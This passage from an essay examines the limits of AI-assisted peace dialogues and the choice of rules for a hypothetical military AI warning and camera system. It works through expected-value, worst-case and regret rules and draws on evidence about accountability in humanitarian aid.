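A more serious complaint is that a balanced dialogue can misrepresent an unbalanced conflict. The participants' votes counted equally, although Israelis and Palestinians did not have equal power. Demands such as recognising both sides' trauma apply to both sides and don't address who controls the land, the borders or the aircraft. Language models can make this worse through false balance, as when they present proven atrocities as matters of opinion. Wählisch and Kufus, who have run digital dialogues, warn that these may reinforce existing inequalities instead of reducing them.

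The imbalance can also come from the data. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024) describes Project Didi, an Israeli start-up that analyses news reports for signs that the public is ready for a deal. Its Palestinian model was not in use, because language models handled Hebrew better than Arabic and there was less Palestinian media to analyse. A mediator who relied on Project Didi would have known far more about one side's mood than the other's.

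Konya and colleagues did take the imbalance seriously. They chose the order of the rounds because of it, and they included Israelis and Palestinians on the technical team and among the reviewers. To stay impartial, they left the word "occupation" out of their own description of the conflict, but they let participants use it. Participants used it in a message to residents, but the letter to world leaders, who have more power to end the occupation, doesn't mention it.

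The letter and the messages answered different prompts, so that omission need not mean that anyone suppressed the subject. But it shows why people should check what a list of common ground leaves out. A statement the groups disagree on may matter more to the weaker side than everything they agree on. Organisers could publish the main disagreements beside the agreements, with people's reasons but without figures that would expose a particular group. Readers would then know that the agreements were only part of what participants wanted.

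No method of counting answers can make people in power act on the result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism calls war "fundamentally a problem of power and politics", and the participants in these dialogues had little power or political influence. Luqman liked the 2020 consultation in Yemen and thought its participants were representative, but she also told the UN that Yemenis were frustrated because "we don't feel that anybody is really listening".

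## What should a designer do when the evidence does not settle what people want?

Some decisions must be made before everyone has had a proper hearing. For example, an army might have spent a month testing an AI system that watches the roads and sky around a market town near a front line. The system sends warnings of incoming attacks to phones and loudspeakers, but its cameras also record who comes to market and whom they meet. Pollsters have reached some of the town's men, few of its women and nobody in the camp outside it, and the bounds on their results allow for a majority on either side. The test ends this week, so somebody has to set the rules for the coming months, even if the rule is to switch the system off until a better survey arrives.

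### Which choices can residents shape?

Some rules in the law of war apply whatever residents want. If the army uses the cameras to find targets, it must not attack civilians (distinction) or cause excessive civilian harm (proportionality), and it must do everything feasible to check its targets and limit the harm (precautions). Human Rights Watch argues that an army can meet these duties only if it can foresee how a system will behave where it is used, and that data from one war may be a poor test for another. It adds that an army that chooses a faster system can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping checks. This is a campaigning organisation's reading of the law, not treaty text, but the opposite reading would let an army avoid its duty to check targets by choosing a faster system.

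A designer should build these rules in as fixed limits and leave them out of any questionnaire. Asking residents whether the army should check its targets would suggest that they could excuse it from doing so.

Residents' values can properly shape most of the rules about warnings and daily life. Residents can choose which languages the warnings use and which places cameras should avoid, such as the women's side of the market or the clinic entrance. They can say whom they would trust with a complaint, and whether compensation for a wrecked shop should go to its owner or to the family that rents it.

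The people the alarm is meant to protect can also decide how sensitive it should be. Suppose traders say they would put up with 20 false alarms to be warned of one real attack. The alarm should then sound whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. An engineer who had never lost a day's trade or sheltered from a missile might have set the threshold at 50 percent.

Other choices remain in dispute. The army may also want to pick targets using footage collected for warnings. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system, while many armed forces consider such systems essential. Residents have a strong claim to influence this choice, because cameras that guide missiles may make their market a target for the other side. But even a large majority couldn't consent for neighbours who object. People also disagree about how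 long the army may keep recordings, whether the police may search them, and whether the system should be there at all.

### Four ways to decide

To simplify, suppose the army can stop the system, continue it unchanged, or restrict it. The restricted system would keep the warnings but stop identifying people, and it would delete recordings after an hour. The designer doesn't know whether most residents would oppose or support the full system if they could answer freely, and gives each option a separate score for each case.

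| | Stop | Restrict | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score if residents oppose the system | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Score if residents support the system | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Worst score | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Greatest regret | 8 | 3 | 10 |

One approach is to act on the best estimate. If *p* is the probability that most residents oppose the system, the expected scores are:

- stop: 10*p*
- restrict: 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 + *p*
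- continue: 8(1 − *p*)

Restricting has the highest expected score when *p* is between 2/9 and 2/3, or about 22 and 67 percent. Stopping is best above that range, and continuing is best below it. Here *p* is the probability that a majority of residents oppose the system, not the share who oppose it, so a reliable poll that found 60 percent opposed would put *p* close to 1.

Restricting can be the right choice even though stopping would be better in one case and continuing would be better in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses an example by Frank Jackson that shows why. A doctor can give a patient with a minor skin complaint drug A, which will help but not cure him. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. If death scores −100, a cure 100 and partial relief 90, B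 and C each have an expected score of 0, against 90 for A. She should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would work better.

A designer who wants to guard against the worst case compares the lowest score of each option and also restricts the system, because a lowest score of 6 is better than one of 0. Minimising regret, the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same case, leads to the same choice. Restricting scores 3 points less than stopping if residents oppose the system and 2 points less than continuing if they support it, so its greatest regret is 3.

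Neither rule depends on how likely each case is. Even if *p* were 0.95, both would keep the cameras running over people who almost certainly didn't want them. The rules make more sense when a designer has no good basis for estimating *p*.

Often the designer can at least give a range for *p*. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected score is 4 to 8 for stopping, 6.4 to 6.8 for restricting and 1.6 to 4.8 for continuing. Stopping scores higher than restricting at one end of the range and lower at the other, so on one permissive view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the designer may choose either. Restricting scores higher than continuing across the whole range, so the designer can rule out continuing without knowing what most residents want.

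Another weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option can change which of the existing ones wins. Suppose the army proposes a fourth option, extending the cameras into people's homes, and scores it −5 if residents oppose the system and 20 if they support it. The greatest regrets become 20 for stopping, 14 for restricting, 12 for continuing and 15 for extending. Continuing now wins, although its own scores haven't changed. An army that wanted to continue could get that result by proposing an extreme option, so the list of options should be settled before anyone scores them.

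An army that sets rules in many towns has more reason to follow its best estimate. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of decisions, would prefer to take the option with the highest expected value every time. If *p* is 0.8 in each of 50 towns, stopping everywhere has a total expected score of 400, compared with 340 for restricting everywhere. But a flaw in the survey method could make the army wrong in all 50 towns at once. A good result in one town also does not help people in another who die because they had no warning.

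The designer can instead let somebody else decide. Leaving the decision to an officer helps only if the officer knows what residents want and has time to think. Human Rights Watch also warns that people tend to defer to a machine's output even when it is wrong. A committee of traders and residents would know more about the town. It could decide when the cameras record, but it couldn't meet in the minute before a missile lands. It would probably be most workable to start with the restricted system and let the committee tighten the rules.

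### Who set the scores?

The designer has set every score so far, and different scores could change the result. Suppose that identifying people would let the system catch bombers whom the restricted version would miss, so continuing scores 18 instead of 8 if residents support it. The greatest regrets are then 18 for stopping, 12 for restricting and 10 for continuing, so the designer would choose to continue.

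The scores in the two cases also have to be on the same scale. If the designer multiplied all the scores in the second case by ten, supporters would still rank the options in the same order, but continuing would win under the regret rule. The same problem arises when people are unsure which moral view is right. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the best-estimate rule for such people, but only where the scores under different moral views are comparable. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins suggests that people should ask how much they would want an option if a moral theory were true, rather than how much value the option has under that theory.

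In the town, asking the residents makes more sense. Interviewers could ask both supporters and opponents how many days without electricity they would accept to get the rule they prefer. Their answers would give a rough common scale for how strongly each side holds its preference, though a family with a generator would find it easier to name a high number.

Some people will object that no score can represent a death. They could instead set a limit on risk and accept a rule only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below, say, 0.1 percent. But a limit of 0.1 percent is hard to justify over 0.2 percent, and small risks add up. If each of 200 separate decisions carries a 0.05 percent chance of killing someone, which is within the limit, the chance of at least one death is about 9.5 percent.

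Applying the limit to each person separately also has odd results. In a town of 5,000, it would allow a rule that gave everyone just under a 0.1 percent risk of death, which could be expected to kill about five people. But it would forbid a rule that gave one person a 0.2 percent risk and put nobody else at risk.

Designers can't choose between these rules without giving deaths some weight. But they can report the expected deaths under each rule separately from the scores for privacy and convenience, so nobody has to guess what went into a total. Similarly, the question about false alarms is useful because traders can answer it without deciding how much a life is worth.

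### Three objections

The first objection is that caution favours whoever already holds power. Restricting the system still leaves the army's cameras on the roofs. Caution also means something different to the army, which worries about missing an attacker, than to residents, who may worry about who will see the recordings. Meg Sattler, who heads Ground Truth Solutions, an organisation that surveys people in crises, makes a similar complaint about aid agencies in *Meg Sattler on Real “Accountability to Affected People”* (2026). She argues that agencies use a narrow idea of risk to keep things as they are, when the risks to affected people should come first. The army could partly meet this objection by having the restricted system expire, and the cameras come down, after 90 days unless it can justify a renewal to the town.

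Doing too little can also kill people. If most residents want the system and the army stops it, some may die in attacks it would have detected. Choosing the option that can be reversed, as designers often prefer to do, doesn't help much here, because nobody can undo a death from a missed warning or recall a leaked recording that shows who met a suspected informer. It is better to separate warning from recording, as the restricted system does, so that warnings can stay on while the argument about recording continues.

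The most serious objection is that a consultation can make a decision look legitimate when the army has already taken it. This has happened in aid work. *Downward accountability mechanism effectiveness by non-governmental organizations in low- and middle-income countries* (Noble, Moinul and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies of how these organisations answer to the people they serve. In one study from Ghana, the organisation set the rules for the whole process, and the people it consulted felt that it was merely informing them. In the Central African Republic, villagers told an aid organisation that they needed schoolrooms, but it built latrines, and they chased it out of the village, as one of them recounts in *Less of the Same*, an episode of the Trumanitarian podcast.

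The army can announce beforehand what it will do with residents' answers. This is a better safeguard than refusing to consult anyone, which would leave the decision entirely to the army. For example, the army could promise to remove the cameras within a week if most people in a random sample object to them. If it won't make any such promise, it should tell residents what it has decided and not call the meeting a consultation.

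### Does feedback change decisions?

Aid agencies have years of experience with this problem. They use the term "accountability to affected people" for giving people information, a say in decisions and a way to complain. The best-documented success in a conflict zone comes from the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where security reviews had counted 140 armed groups. *New Mixed Methods Approach for Monitoring Community Perceptions of Ebola* (Earle-Richardson, Erlach et al., 2021) describes how more than 800 Red Cross volunteers visited homes and wrote down whatever people said about the disease. They collected 292,232 comments from communities with recent cases. Staff sorted these by subject and regularly sent summaries to the people running the response.

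In more than 14,000 comments, people asked for wider or different vaccination, and in June 2019 officials made more people eligible for the vaccine. Response leaders also hired more local health workers and used fewer vehicles. Burial teams offered transparent body bags, and comments about stolen organs and bodies became less common. According to field reports, the feedback contributed to more than 25 actions.

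Earle-Richardson and colleagues worked for the organisations that ran the system, and "contributed" doesn't mean the feedback was decisive. The World Health Organization attributed the new vaccination strategy to insecurity as well as feedback. Comments expressing mistrust of treatment centres showed no clear decline. The people running the response also needed residents to accept vaccines and safe burials, so listening served their own aims. An army that wants to keep its recordings has less reason to listen. ODI's *Unpicking the assumptions of the accountability to affected people agenda* argues that the feedback most useful for making a project efficient may not be the kind that gives people more power.

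Elsewhere the results are much weaker. ALNAP's *Putting people at the centre*, a briefing from a network that studies humanitarian work, reports that by 2021 most of the aid system's country teams had an accountability framework. Yet only 33 percent of aid recipients surveyed for ALNAP's 2022 review said they could give feedback or complain, a smaller share than in the previous review. Even people who were satisfied with the reply to their feedback didn't find the aid itself any more relevant.

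More recent evaluations show some progress. Itad (2026), a consultancy that evaluated UNICEF's work from 2020 to 2025, found that the agency had expanded its ways of listening, but that how much these influenced decisions varied and often depended on individual enthusiasts. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from more than 200 organisations, found that standards and complaint systems had multiplied without consistently changing behaviour. Organisations that repeatedly measured themselves against a common standard did improve, though those that volunteer for this may already be more motivated. Community engagement was among the first things cut when budgets shrank.

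The United Nations' humanitarian office (OCHA) is more positive. Its *Putting people and communities at the centre of humanitarian action* reports that a feedback platform in Afghanistan led agencies to adjust their work and move funds. This is encouraging, but OCHA coordinates the work it describes, so its account may not be impartial.

Lack of money and authority explains part of the gap. Donors usually commit funds to particular activities before anyone consults the community, and the staff who hear complaints often can't change the project. In a Ugandan pilot described in *Human rights-based accountability for sexual and reproductive health and rights*, officials most often blamed a lack of resources when they couldn't resolve a complaint. ALNAP reports that in Afghanistan the World Food Programme held back half a percent of its funds to help people whom the original distribution list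 had missed. The army in the market town could likewise reserve money for compensation and engineers' time for changing the software, so that officers could act on complaints as well as record them.

### Asking again after the decision

The first rules should be provisional, and later surveys can show whether to change them. Suppose a designer uses the best-estimate rule and starts with *p* at one half. The designer should stop the system if the new evidence is more than twice as likely if residents oppose the system as if they support it. The designer should return to the full system only if the evidence is more than 3.5 times as likely if residents support the system as if they oppose it.

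Repeated surveys have to be large enough to detect a change. If each round uses a separate random sample of 400 people, a shift of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance. Researchers can also take the results back to residents. When Ground Truth Solutions did this in Burkina Faso, people quickly pointed out results that were wrong or out of date, according to Groupe URD's *Systems change inside and out*.

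People may stop answering if their answers change nothing. Sattler says that many have given up on agencies' feedback systems for this reason. If the angriest residents drop out first, later surveys will show rising satisfaction even if nobody has become happier. Interviewers should therefore try to reach people who have stopped taking part and ask them why.

Complaints can reveal problems between surveys, but they can't show how common a problem is. Earle-Richardson and colleagues note that the Red Cross comments were more negative than survey answers from the same areas. Complaints may fall because the army has fixed the problem or because people have become afraid to mention it. The town should have at least one channel that the army doesn't run. The Ugandan pilot used an independent ombudsperson who could take complaints to officials above the local health centre.

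Local representatives can respond faster than a survey, but someone has to test their claim to speak for the town. In Uganda, refugees elect committees down to the village level, and representatives from a national forum take their concerns to the government. ALNAP doubts this system would work under a government hostile to refugees. Existing officials can be a poor substitute for such representatives. Shao, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *One Health preparedness for Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, cite a survey of 961 adults in two Congolese cities in which only 31.9 percent thought local authorities represented them.

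Interviewers could privately ask a random sample of residents whether they accept the committee and who they think it leaves out. They could also have the committee predict residents' answers to harmless questions, such as when the market should open, and then check the predictions. A committee that gets these badly wrong probably doesn't know what people think about cameras either. Accurate predictions wouldn't be enough, since a warlord who knows the residents well might predict their answers too. Residents also need a way to replace members. Where armed groups kill local leaders, members may need to keep their role secret.

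Finally, the army should publish what residents asked for, what it changed and when, and why it refused the rest. *Recommendations for the COVID-19 Response at the National Level* describes how researchers kept an online record during the Ebola outbreak of the actions that followed from each study. Publicity may not be enough to make an organisation respond. Loop, an independent platform that displays people's comments on aid, was running in six countries by 2023, but many of the larger agencies made little use of it and faced no penalty for ignoring it. The rules for the market town should therefore let an outside body suspend recording if the army leaves complaints unanswered past a fixed deadline.
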